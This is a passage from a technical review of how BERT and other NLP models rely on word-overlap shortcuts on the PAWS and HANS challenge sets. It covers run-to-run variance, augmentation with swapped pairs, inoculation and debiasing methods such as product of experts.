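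A model that always answered "paraphrase" would therefore score between 28% and 31%, and the bag-of-words model scored in that range. BERT did only slightly better, at 33.5%. If it labelled every paraphrase correctly, it recognised between 3% and 8% of the non-paraphrases. For example, it labelled "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" as paraphrases.

The cutoff could explain some of this. A model gives each pair a score and labels it a paraphrase if the score is above 0.5, a cutoff that suits QQP. If swapped non-paraphrases scored a little lower than true paraphrases, a stricter cutoff would separate them. The last column of the table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible cutoff. Precision is the share of pairs labelled "paraphrase" that are paraphrases, and recall is the share of all paraphrases that the model finds. Ranking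 the pairs at random gives an area roughly equal to the share of paraphrases, here 28% to 31%. The six models scored between 26.3% and 37.9%, compared with 89.5% to 96.3% on QQP, so no cutoff would have helped much.

DIIN trained on QQP had a similar result on the Wikipedia part of PAWS, where its area under the precision-recall curve was 46.0% and about 44% of the pairs are paraphrases.

### Inference in HANS

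McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. Half of the HANS examples are entailed, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% overall.

| Model | MNLI (%) | Words overlap, entailed (%) | Words overlap, not entailed (%) | Unbroken stretch, not entailed (%) | Grammatical unit, not entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
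| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT's 16% accuracy on non-entailed examples with overlapping words is an average over constructions with very different results. It labelled 39% of the conjunctions correctly, 25% of the examples with prepositional phrases, 18% of those with relative clauses, and 0% of the subject-object swaps and passives. Even for conjunctions, its answers depended only weakly on whether the hypothesis was entailed. It answered "entailment" for 77% of the entailed examples and 61% of the non-entailed ones.

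Crowdworkers who labelled HANS examples, by contrast, made about as many errors on entailed examples as on non-entailed ones. People find subject-object swaps easy, but on a few other constructions they do use something like the overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said that Jerry had played the violin.

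BERT probably had the information it needed to handle the swaps. Earlier work had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed its failure mostly to MNLI, because training on that dataset did little to make BERT use this ability when judging inferences. Model design also matters, since the tree-based SPINN, trained on the same data, did better than DA and ESIM on the two narrower heuristics.

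### Comparisons and altered captions

Dasgupta and colleagues tested InferSent, a model that uses a recurrent network to turn each sentence into a vector and then compares the two vectors. It reached 84.8% on SNLI. On each type of comparison pair, an order-blind model can score at most 50%:

| Type of hypothesis | Bag-of-words model (%) | InferSent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as the premise | 50.0 | 50.4 |
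| "Less" in place of "more" | 30.2 | 50.4 |
| Added "not" | 49.0 | 45.2 |

When the premise and hypothesis contained the same words, InferSent mostly predicted "entailment". When they differed only in that the hypothesis had "less" instead of "more", or an added "not", it mostly predicted "contradiction", regardless of word order. Both patterns fit its training data, since about 60% of the SNLI pairs that contain a negation or a pair of opposites are contradictions.

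InferSent's 45.2% is below what a model that ignores word order can reach, so it was using word order in some way. If X is more cheerful than Z, then "Z is not more cheerful than X" is true, even though the names are reversed. InferSent answered "entailment" more often for the false hypothesis, "X is not more cheerful than Z", which keeps the names in their original order. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat a change in word order as evidence against entailment, a rule that works for the first type of pair but fails for this one.

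BERT also did poorly on comparisons. Dasgupta and colleagues made two sets of comparison pairs in which both sentences use the same words. After training on MNLI, BERT labelled every entailed pair in these sets correctly, but only 28% of the short non-entailed pairs and 26% of the long ones.

Nie and colleagues trained seven models on SNLI, and all reached at least 85% accuracy on its development set. When the subject and object of a caption were swapped, the models labelled 84.9% to 99.7% of the pairs "entailment", compared with 2% for people. That label is wrong whether such pairs are contradictory or neutral, so doubts about which applies make little difference to the result.

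When an adjective was moved from one noun to another, six of the models gave the correct answer, "neutral", for fewer than 10% of the pairs. DIIN was correct on 44.6%, probably because its convolutional layers process neighbouring words together and an adjective stands next to its noun. Subjects and objects are further apart, and DIIN labelled only 4.5% of subject-object swaps as contradictions.

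Nie and colleagues also measured how much word order contributes to ordinary test scores. They replaced the recurrent layers of three models with layers that process each word by itself, and trained them again. In a separate experiment, they kept two of the models intact but shuffled the words of every training sentence. They then tested all of the models on normal sentences:

| Model | SNLI and MNLI accuracy, original (%) | Points lost without recurrence | Points lost after training on shuffled words |
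|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | 72.8 to 86.5 | 1.5 to 2.9 | not tested |
| ESIM | 76.2 to 88.2 | 5.8 to 7.2 | 1.4 to 2.5 |
| DR-BiLSTM | 76.9 to 88.3 | 5.5 to 6.8 | 1.4 to 4.2 |

Shuffling may reduce accuracy less because a recurrent layer can still combine information from different words, even when their order is meaningless. In both experiments, a model with little or no access to word order kept most of its accuracy on the standard sets. A high score on those sets is therefore weak evidence that a model understands sentence structure. However, the control does not prove that the original models ignored word order, and evidence for that has to come from the swapped pairs.

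### Differences between training runs

The HANS result for BERT came from one trained model. To find out how typical it was, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On MNLI's development set, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the non-entailed examples in HANS whose words overlap, they ranged from 5% to 55%:

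| Construction | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All five | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |

The original BERT score of 16% was one standard deviation below the mean across runs. Its 0% on subject-object swaps was bad luck, since the average run got 19% of them right and the best run 66%. Its failure on passives was typical, because no run scored above 4%. A single run could therefore support the claim that BERT trained on MNLI fails on passives, but not that it always fails on subject-object swaps.

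The spread matters even more when researchers compare training methods. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 17 points (12 × √2). If two methods were equally good and their scores followed a bell curve, the scores from one run of each would still differ by 17 points or more about a third of the time. Averaging ten runs of each method would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 5 points.

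McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can reach many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that chance decides which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 models, one that made some use of sentence structure and another that behaved much like a bag-of-words model. The groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, so the loss would rise along the way if one gradually changed the weights of a model in one group into those of a model in the other.

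Some of the variation may come from a general reluctance to answer "entailment". *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that, for each HANS heuristic, models that did better on non-entailed examples tended to do worse on entailed ones. For the lexical-overlap heuristic, this reluctance can explain only a small part of the range, because all 100 of McCoy, Min and Linzen's runs scored at least 93% on entailed examples. The run that reached 55% on non-entailed examples was therefore better at telling the two kinds apart.

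All 100 runs also misclassified the same 526 of the 9,815 examples in MNLI's own development set. At least one of these resembles a word-swapped pair. In the premise, Ca'daan leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, but in the hypothesis he borrows Whitebelly.

### Larger models and longer training

Bandel and colleagues compared models of different sizes after one and six epochs (passes through the training data). They reported the median score from six training runs of each model. RoBERTa is a later model with the same basic design as BERT but more pretraining. The last column, added for this report, is the sum of the two accuracies minus 100. A model that always gives the same answer or guesses at random scores 0, and a perfect model scores 100.

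| Model | Epochs | Entailed (%) | Not entailed (%) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 5.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 18.7 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 50.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 74.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 81.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 |

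These scores are for the part of HANS that tests overlapping words, which RoBERTa-large nearly solved without training on any swapped pairs. The model evidently learned enough from the few exceptions in MNLI. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples rose by only 1.5 points between the first and sixth epochs, so the standard test barely reflected the change.

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by subtracting a model's accuracy on non-entailed examples from its accuracy on entailed ones. Random guessing would score 0, so a low score doesn't show that a model can distinguish the two. With longer training, BERT-base's score fell from 93.7 to 18.5, mostly because it answered "entailment" less often. After six epochs, it gave that answer for 62.0% of the entailed examples and 56.5% of the others. BERT-large and RoBERTa did get better at distinguishing the two.

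Training for longer does not always help. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar compared three epochs of training with twenty. On all the non-entailed examples in HANS, BERT's accuracy rose only from 29.3% to 32.6%, and RoBERTa's stayed at 48.2%. Most of the improvement may come in the first few epochs, or it may depend on other training settings.

PAWS remained much harder. RoBERTa-large, trained on QQP for six epochs, labelled 94.8% of the paraphrases correctly but only 23.9% of the non-paraphrases. ELECTRA-large, another relative of BERT, did best, with 93.7% and 42.0% respectively. PAWS may be harder partly because QQP contains even fewer counterexamples than MNLI, and partly because PAWS sentences are more varied than the HANS templates.

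Bandel and colleagues think larger models learn more from rare examples because of their pretraining. As indirect evidence, they compared pretrained models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on ordinary and improbable sentences. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa had 4% to 8% lower perplexity than the base versions on ordinary sentences, but 15% to 33% lower on improbable ones.

### Natural sentences and low overlap

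Template sentences are unusual, and a model might fail on them because they look nothing like its training data. PAWS and the altered captions already make this unlikely as a full explanation, since they start from real sentences. *Looking at the Overlooked* provides a further check with unaltered SNLI pairs. Rajaee and colleagues trained models on MNLI and sorted their SNLI results by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise:

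| Overlap | BERT, entailed (%) | BERT, not entailed (%) | RoBERTa, entailed (%) | RoBERTa, not entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| 0% | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

At full overlap, the models failed on natural captions much as they did on HANS. Rajaee and colleagues note that rare groups in SNLI contain a lot of noise, so the exact figures are uncertain, and mislabelled pairs would make the models look worse than they are.

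The failure almost disappears when the hypothesis contains a word that is not in the premise. One SNLI pair, for example, only changes two men in wheelchairs to two women, so a model can solve it by comparing "men" with "women". This suggests, more precisely, that the shortcut is to answer "entailment" unless a word in the hypothesis does not fit the premise. InferSent's answers to "more" and "less" also fit this description.

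At low overlap, the models made the opposite error, rejecting many true hypotheses that used different words, such as "People are outside" for a premise about a couple sitting in the grass. Among pairs with some overlap but less than 20%, BERT recognised only 55.5% of the entailed hypotheses. HANS and PAWS are not designed to detect this error because their pairs have high overlap.

### Shifted labels

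Another objection is that the two datasets have different label proportions. About 89% of the full-overlap examples in MNLI are entailed, compared with half in HANS. A model that is unsure about such an example does well on MNLI by guessing "entailment", so low accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS might reflect a guess that is sensible for MNLI but not for HANS.

The objection is fair, but most of the models still show little grasp of word order. A model with some grasp of it should answer "entailment" less often when the label is "not entailed", even if it leans towards that answer overall. DA and ESIM showed almost no such difference on HANS, and BERT's was about 11 points in the lexical-overlap cases. The areas under the curve for PAWS support the same conclusion.

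Merging MNLI's neutral and contradiction labels before training did not help either. When McCoy and colleagues tried this, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed examples with overlapping words was 4% instead of 16%, a difference well within ordinary variation between runs.

The same objection applies to claims of improvement. Rajaee and colleagues tested two "debiasing" methods, which try to reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts without adding swapped pairs:

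| Training of BERT | HANS, entailed (%) | HANS, not entailed (%) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.5 | 29.3 | 27.8 |
| Product of experts | 71.6 | 62.2 | 33.8 |
| Further training on "forgettable" examples | 91.8 | 55.9 | 47.7 |

A product of experts first trains a weak model to pick up superficial cues, then trains the main model to learn what the weak one misses. It more than doubled BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed examples, but most of this gain came from answering "entailment" less often. The other method continues training on examples that a bag-of-words model never learned or learned and then forgot, and produced a larger gain beyond that effect. Neither method reduced the errors at low overlap.

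### Inside the models

Test scores alone cannot show how a model reaches its answers, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Rajaee and colleagues tested when the overlap heuristic appears. Before any fine-tuning, they had BERT judge HANS examples by filling a gap in a sentence with "yes", "maybe" or "no". It labelled 57.5% of the entailed examples and 53.1% of the non-entailed ones correctly. After fine-tuning on just 32 examples, the figures were 98.3% and 3.3%.

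The researchers concluded that the bias comes from fine-tuning. The speed of the change supports this, but the result before fine-tuning is weak evidence. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was only 42.0% at that point, and a model that can barely do the task has little chance to show a preference for any shortcut. Samples balanced by overlap and label reduced the bias somewhat, but even with the largest of these, accuracy on the non-entailed examples averaged only 15.8% and varied greatly from run to run.

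In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and then removed as many of its attention heads as possible while keeping its answers on MNLI nearly unchanged. An attention head is a small unit that determines which other words each word takes information from. They repeated the process 12 times with different random settings.

With half of BERT removed, the remaining subnetworks scored within 3 percentage points of the full model on MNLI but differed greatly from one another on HANS. One scored 41.4% on subject-object swaps and 18.0% on "if" clauses ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept"), while another scored 19.5% on the swaps and 50.2% on the "if" clauses. With 70% removed, the subnetworks still scored about 75% on MNLI but failed on almost all the non-entailed HANS examples. A small part of BERT that follows the heuristics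 can therefore achieve most of the full model's accuracy on MNLI.

Nine attention heads survived in all of these networks, and they were present before BERT began to improve on HANS. Four of them mainly link words that occur in both sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar heads in a BERT model trained on QQP. These heads are direct evidence of a word-matching mechanism, but even a model that uses word order correctly needs to find shared words when it compares two sentences.

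Removing these heads sharply lowered BERT's accuracy on the difficult HANS examples. If the shortcut were a separate part of the network, removing them should have made BERT better at swapped pairs. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT first learns to match words, then adds heads that use those matches to take account of sentence structure.

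## What models learn when swapped pairs are added to training

If models fail on swapped pairs because standard training data contains so few of them, adding more should help. Three of the teams that built such pairs tried this and tested each model on new pairs of the same kind. Most models that can represent word order improved greatly, some to nearly 100%, while models that can't represent it learned little. The high scores are harder to interpret than the earlier failures, because a model can also score well by learning patterns that come from how the pairs were made.

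### Gains on PAWS

Zhang and colleagues added the 11,988 training pairs from the Quora part of PAWS to the QQP training set and trained their six models again. They then tested them on the 677 development pairs:

| Model | Accuracy, QQP only (%) | Accuracy, QQP and PAWS (%) | Area under the curve, QQP only (%) | Area under the curve, QQP and PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOW | 29.0 | 30.0 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
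| BiLSTM | 34.8 | 57.6 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
| ESIM | 38.9 | 66.5 | 26.9 | 48.1 |
| DecAtt | 33.3 | 67.4 | 26.3 | 51.1 |
| DIIN | 32.8 | 83.8 | 32.4 | 77.8 |
| BERT | 33.5 | 85.0 | 35.1 | 83.1 |

Adding swapped pairs to training did not reduce BERT's accuracy on ordinary QQP pairs, which stayed at 90.5%. DIIN did almost as well as BERT, although it has 590,000 parameters rather than more than 100 million and uses no pre-training apart from its word vectors. A model can therefore learn from these pairs without large-scale pre-training.

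Roughly 70% of the test pairs are non-paraphrases, so a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would be more accurate than BiLSTM, ESIM or DecAtt. These three models did learn something, since their areas under the precision-recall curve are around 50%, compared with about 30% for a random ranking.

DecAtt ignores word order but still improved, probably because the words alone give some information about the label. For example, swapping the two items in a question about "the difference between" them rarely changes its meaning, so an order-blind model can learn that such phrases are more common in paraphrases. The bag-of-words model cannot learn this because it compares one vector per sentence, and two sentences with the same words have almost the same vector, whatever the words are.

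Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of added pairs for BERT and DIIN. With 6,000 pairs, less than 2% of the size of QQP, the area under the curve rose from about 30% to 74% for both models. The remaining 6,000 or so pairs added another 4 points for DIIN and 9 for BERT. Neither model's score had levelled off, so more pairs would probably have helped.

For Wikipedia, the team trained the models on PAWS pairs alone. In a second version, they first trained each model on the 656,000 pairs whose labels come only from the way each pair was generated, then fine-tuned it on the 49,401 pairs with human labels:

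| Model | Accuracy, human labels only (%) | Accuracy with pre-training on automatic labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BOW | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| DecAtt | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| DecAtt with BiLSTM | 68.6 | 88.8 |
| ESIM | 67.2 | 81.9 |
| BiLSTM | 71.1 | 80.8 |
| DIIN | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| BERT | 90.4 | 91.9 |

The third row gives the most informative comparison. Zhang and colleagues replaced DecAtt's word vectors with the output of a BiLSTM, so that each word's representation reflected the words around it, and changed nothing else in the model. The original DecAtt gained nothing from the 656,000 extra pairs, but the modified version reached 88.8% accuracy with them.

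BERT and DIIN may have learned similar things, since they got many of the same Wikipedia test pairs wrong. DIIN failed on 59% of the 687 pairs that BERT got wrong, but on no more than about 11% of all test pairs. This suggests that the two models' errors are correlated, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that they are not, given that DIIN got 280 of the 687 pairs right. Some of the pairs that both models got wrong may simply have wrong labels.

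### Gains on HANS

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples to MNLI, about 8% of its original size. The added examples came from the same 30 templates as HANS, but none of them appeared in the test set.

| Model | Words overlap, not entailed (%) | Unbroken stretch, not entailed (%) | Grammatical unit, not entailed (%) | MNLI before (%) | MNLI after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 26 | 74 | 100 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
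| ESIM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| SPINN | 90 | 100 | 100 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84.1 | 84.4 |

Before swapped pairs were added to training, most of the HANS scores were close to zero. After they were added, all four models still labelled at least 92% of the entailed examples correctly, so they did not improve by rejecting everything.

DA, the order-blind model, solved the grammatical-unit templates because a single word often determines the answer. "Certainly the artists saw the authors" entails "The artists saw the authors", but "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not. Passives contain no such word. "The senators were helped by the managers" entails "The managers helped the senators" but not "The senators helped the managers", and DA cannot distinguish the two hypotheses.

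DA also lost 6.4 points on MNLI. In the original training set, 89% of the examples whose words all match are entailed. After the swapped pairs are added, only 53% are, so a complete match barely helps predict the label. But such examples make up only 0.6% of MNLI, too few to explain the loss alone. DA probably also relies less on partial overlap, which is a helpful cue on ordinary examples. SPINN lost 3.1 points even though it learned the new examples well. BERT and ESIM gained 0.3 points, which is too small to mean much.

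McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could have reached the near-perfect scores by memorising the 30 templates. The templates contain patterns that are not rules of English. For instance, only the subject-object template reuses every word of the premise, and its hypotheses are never entailed. A model could learn that the same words in a new order are never entailed, which is wrong for "The judge met the lawyer" and "The lawyer met the judge", which entail each other.

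### Passives, names and dates

Kim and colleagues retrained three models on SNLI with added passives and passive reversals, and on FEVER with added person reversals or invented birth and death dates. One of the models, FTLM, is the Transformer language model that OpenAI released in 2018, fine-tuned here for natural language inference.

| Test set | DA, before and after (%) | ESIM, before and after (%) | FTLM, before and after (%) |
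|---|---|---|---|
| Passives | 83.0, 73.3 | 80.8, 86.7 | 84.3, 89.2 |
| Passive reversals | 1.1, 50.4 | 1.4, 98.3 | 5.4, 99.2 |
| Person reversals | 4.3, 14.5 | 2.9, 62.3 | 0.0, 75.4 |
| Birth and death dates | 29.1, 47.0 | 31.3, 96.8 | 29.5, 99.3 |

Accuracy on the original SNLI test set changed by less than a point for every model. DA again could not learn the distinction, because it treats a passive and its reversal as the same input. It got about half of the reversals right and became worse at the ordinary passives.

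The other two models did much worse on person reversals than on passive reversals. One reason is that person reversals made up only about 0.5% of the training data (3,154 examples). The test set also had only 69 pairs, of which ESIM got 43 right and FTLM 52, so each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

Training on the date examples also slightly improved all three models' performance on the original FEVER test set, perhaps because 4% of its claims contain "born" or "died" and the added examples gave the models more training on such claims.

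### Missing examples or a limited model

When a model fails on a challenge set, the fault may lie in its training data or in its design. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way of telling these apart. They take a model trained on standard data, continue training it on a small number of challenge examples, and then test it on both the original and the challenge test sets. The name compares the few challenge examples to a vaccine. There are three main outcomes:

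| Outcome | Original test set | Challenge test set | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | Rises to about the same level | The original data lacked such examples |
| 2 | Unchanged | Unchanged | The model has a fundamental weakness |
| 3 | Falls | May or may not rise | The two datasets conflict, for example in their label proportions or artifacts |

Liu and colleagues applied this to several "stress tests" for models trained on MNLI. One, called word overlap, adds "and true is true" to the end of each hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. It involves no swapping, and the added words reduce the overlap. After extra training on only 100 such examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI, ESIM had closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on the two test sets. Extra training on misspelled sentences barely helped, even for a version of ESIM that reads individual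 letters.

A stress test on numbers produced the third outcome. After training on 100 examples, ESIM closed the entire gap but became worse on MNLI. It probably didn't learn arithmetic from so few examples, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could correctly answer more than 80% of the test. In 35% of the examples, the hypothesis contains "more than" or "less than", and 95% of these are labelled neutral.

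In the PAWS and HANS experiments, researchers mixed in thousands of examples from the start, so this is not strictly inoculation, but the same reasoning applies. BERT on both datasets and ESIM on HANS match the first outcome: they could use word order but had seen too few examples that required it. The bag-of-words model on PAWS matches the second, with no real improvement. DA on HANS looks like the third, since it learned some templates but lost accuracy on MNLI. However, HANS and MNLI conflict only for a model that ignores word order, because BERT and ESIM learned both without difficulty.

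A model can score poorly after training on swapped pairs because it has seen too few of them, not because it has reached its limit. ESIM solved HANS, but with 11,988 added pairs it scored only 66.5% on the Quora part of PAWS. On the Wikipedia part, it scored 67.2% after training on nearly 50,000 human-labelled pairs. Pre-training on the larger, automatically labelled set raised this to 81.9%, so a lack of examples explained much of the problem. There is a stronger case that DecAtt has a fundamental limit, because its design makes it insensitive to word order however much data it gets.

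Inoculation cannot show what a successful model has learned, as the test on numbers showed. *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019) describes an extension that solves part of this problem. It uses templates to generate varied premises and hypotheses for one type of inference, and the researchers choose one way in which the test examples differ from the training examples. A model that has learned only the form of its training examples should do worse as that difference grows.

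### Clues to how a pair was made

The bag-of-words model scores 55.8% on the Wikipedia part of PAWS. This is a useful baseline because 55.8% of the pairs there are non-paraphrases, so always answering "not a paraphrase" would get the same score. BERT scores far higher, at 90.4%, but a model could also beat the baseline by recognising how the researchers produced each pair.

Annotators judged 88% of the Wikipedia swaps to be non-paraphrases and 95% of the back translations to be paraphrases. Suppose a model could tell whether swapping played any part in making a pair, and answered "not a paraphrase" if it did and "paraphrase" if it did not. It would be right on about 93% of the final Wikipedia set, slightly more than BERT's best score of 91.9%. This is a rough estimate from the published counts, and it assumes that the set includes all 26,897 back translations. The model would get 25,521 of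 those right, along with about 35,100 of the other 38,500 pairs.

BERT's accuracy on Wikipedia therefore cannot by itself rule out that the model only detects swaps. This possibility is an inference from the counts, and nobody has shown that BERT works this way. Detecting swaps would be a concern if the model relied on a clue within a single sentence. A swapped sentence may sound slightly unnatural or describe something unlikely, and a model could learn to reject such sentences without looking at the other sentence in the pair. If the model instead compares the two sentences and notices that two names have changed places, it is using word order, which is what PAWS is meant to teach.

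The effect of the automatic labels fits this suspicion but does not confirm it. These labels record only how each pair was generated, yet training on them first improved every model except the bag-of-words model and the plain DecAtt. The models could have improved by learning to spot swapped sentences or by learning to recognise paraphrases, since most of the automatic labels are also correct paraphrase labels.

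Better evidence comes from the Quora part of PAWS, where every pair is a swap. Detecting the swap is not enough there, since a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score only about 70%. BERT reached 85.0%. Its area under the curve was 83.1%, compared with 51.1% for DecAtt, which ignores word order. BERT must have learned something that separates swaps that change the meaning from swaps that do not, and much of this was not available from the words alone. It could still have used a subtler clue, since swaps that change the meaning might also produce stranger sentences.

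Kim and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only one sentence of each pair, so it could not compare word order between the two. It still recognised 96% of the passive reversals. The scores of 98% and 99% for ESIM and FTLM on those reversals are therefore weak evidence that they learned to use word order. Their smaller gains on person reversals, to 62% and 75%, are more convincing despite the tiny test set, because those sentences are mostly plausible.

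*A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) reports that a model given only the hypotheses scores between 48.2% and 50.4% on HANS, about the same as guessing. But that model had not trained on HANS-like examples, so it had no chance to learn clues specific to the templates. For example, hypotheses of the form "The senators paid in the office" are never entailed, and those that begin with a bare plural, such as "Professors mentioned the lawyer", are always entailed.

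Zhang and colleagues report no single-sentence test for PAWS. Another useful check would be to score models separately on the swaps that are paraphrases and the back translations that are not, because a model that only detects swaps would get nearly all of these wrong.

### Changing the training objective instead

Another approach leaves the data as it is and gives less weight to examples that a shortcut already gets right. In the product of experts, the best-known version, researchers combine the main model's predictions with those of a weaker "bias-only" model that can use nothing but the shortcut:

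p(y) = m(y) b(y) / Σ m(y′) b(y′)

Here m(y) is the main model's probability for label y, b(y) is the bias-only model's, and the sum runs over all labels. Training adjusts the main model so that the combined probability p is high for the correct label. Afterwards, the researchers discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

In MNLI, for example, 89% of the examples in which all the words match are labelled entailment, so a bias-only model might give entailment a probability of 0.89 for each of them. If neutral and contradiction are treated as one label and the main model starts undecided, at 0.5, the combined probability of entailment is also 0.89. With the usual loss, each correction to the main model's score is as large as the gap between the combined probability and the right answer, which is 0.11 for an entailed example and 0.89 for a non-entailed one.

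Without the bias-only model, both corrections would be 0.5, and the 2,158 entailed examples would easily outweigh the 261 others. Adding it makes the two totals equal, at about 233 each (2,158 × 0.108 and 261 × 0.892). Treating matching words as a sign of entailment then no longer helps the main model, so it has to learn another way to distinguish the two groups.

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) applies this method to HANS. Its bias-only model takes as input features such as the percentage of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. BERT trained this way scored 67.9% on HANS and 83.0% on MNLI. A recurrent model gained only about three points on HANS and reached 53.7%, little better than guessing.

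In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), the two models train together rather than one after the other. A variant called debiased focal loss directly reduces the weight of easy examples. It multiplies each example's loss by (1 − b)^γ, where b is the probability the bias-only model gives the correct label and γ controls the strength of the effect. With γ = 3, the setting chosen for HANS, an example with b = 0.89 keeps only about 0.1% of its weight.

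This variant scored 2.8 points higher on HANS than the best result in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. But HANS has no development set, and both teams used the test set to choose between versions of their models, which inflates the scores. Unlike augmentation, these methods are meant to work without any HANS examples, so using HANS to select a model weakens the comparison.

The bias-only model also has to capture the right shortcut. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) compares several biased models in a closely related method. The one hand-designed to use word overlap led to the largest improvement on HANS. A model given only the hypothesis helped less because it could not represent overlap.

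*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that checks whether an example has the pattern. Statistical tests select the patterns that predict a label. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer. If this makes the classifier less confident in the label associated with the pattern, the classifier was relying on that pattern. On MNLI, the method found ten patterns, three of them forms of word overlap. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six.

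Ravuru and Srivastava used these patterns for a product of experts and several other methods. For one of them, they fine-tuned the model on groups of training examples balanced by pattern and label. The figures are means and standard deviations over three training runs:

| Model | Training | HANS overall (%) | Words overlap, not entailed (%) | Unbroken stretch, not entailed (%) | Grammatical unit, not entailed (%) |
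|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.9 |
| BERT | Balanced groups | 56.8 ± 3.5 | 27.2 ± 18.1 | 6.2 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 1.7 |
| BERT | Product of experts | 63.8 ± 4.1 | 54.3 ± 18.9 | 15.3 ± 2.7 | 29.0 ± 1.9 |
| RoBERTa | Standard | 74.5 ± 1.4 | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 40.7 ± 4.4 |
| RoBERTa | Product of experts | 78.0 ± 1.1 | 88.4 ± 2.9 | 36.4 ± 5.1 | 52.0 ± 4.4 |

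BERT's rise from 9.5% to 54.3% is the most striking result but also one of the least certain. With three runs and a standard deviation of 18.9 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 6 to 84 points. The starting point was also low compared with the 100 ordinary training runs by McCoy, Min and Linzen, in which BERT averaged 28% on the same kind of example and reached 55% in the best run. The improvements on the other two kinds of example are smaller but much more consistent.

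The averages imply that BERT still labelled about 95% of the entailed examples correctly, so its gain did not come mainly from avoiding the answer "entailment". Ravuru and Srivastava state a slightly higher figure, over 97%.

Even so, 63.8% is far below the 100% that BERT reached after training on HANS-like examples. The two scores measure different things, because McCoy and colleagues' model was trained on all 30 templates, whereas the product of experts was trained only on MNLI. The lower score may better indicate how a model would handle a construction missing from its training data.

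The main model can still encode overlap after debiasing. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that a small classifier detected overlap from a model's internal representations more easily after debiasing than after ordinary fine-tuning, and most easily in the model that improved most on HANS. This result fits Bhaskar and colleagues' conclusion that BERT builds its use of sentence structure on word matching.

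## Transfer to other constructions and test sets

A model that does well on new swapped pairs of the kind it trained on may have learned very little about word order in general. To find out, researchers keep the task the same and change the test. They train a model on one sentence construction and test it on another, for example, or train it on questions and test it on encyclopedia sentences. The results can point to three different outcomes:

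| Outcome | What the model has learned | Expected result on new constructions |
|---|---|---|
| General use of word order | To work out who does what from the order of the words and the grammar | Better at telling entailed from non-entailed hypotheses |
| Narrower rule | A rule that holds for the added pairs and others built like them | Better on similar constructions, no better or even worse on the rest |
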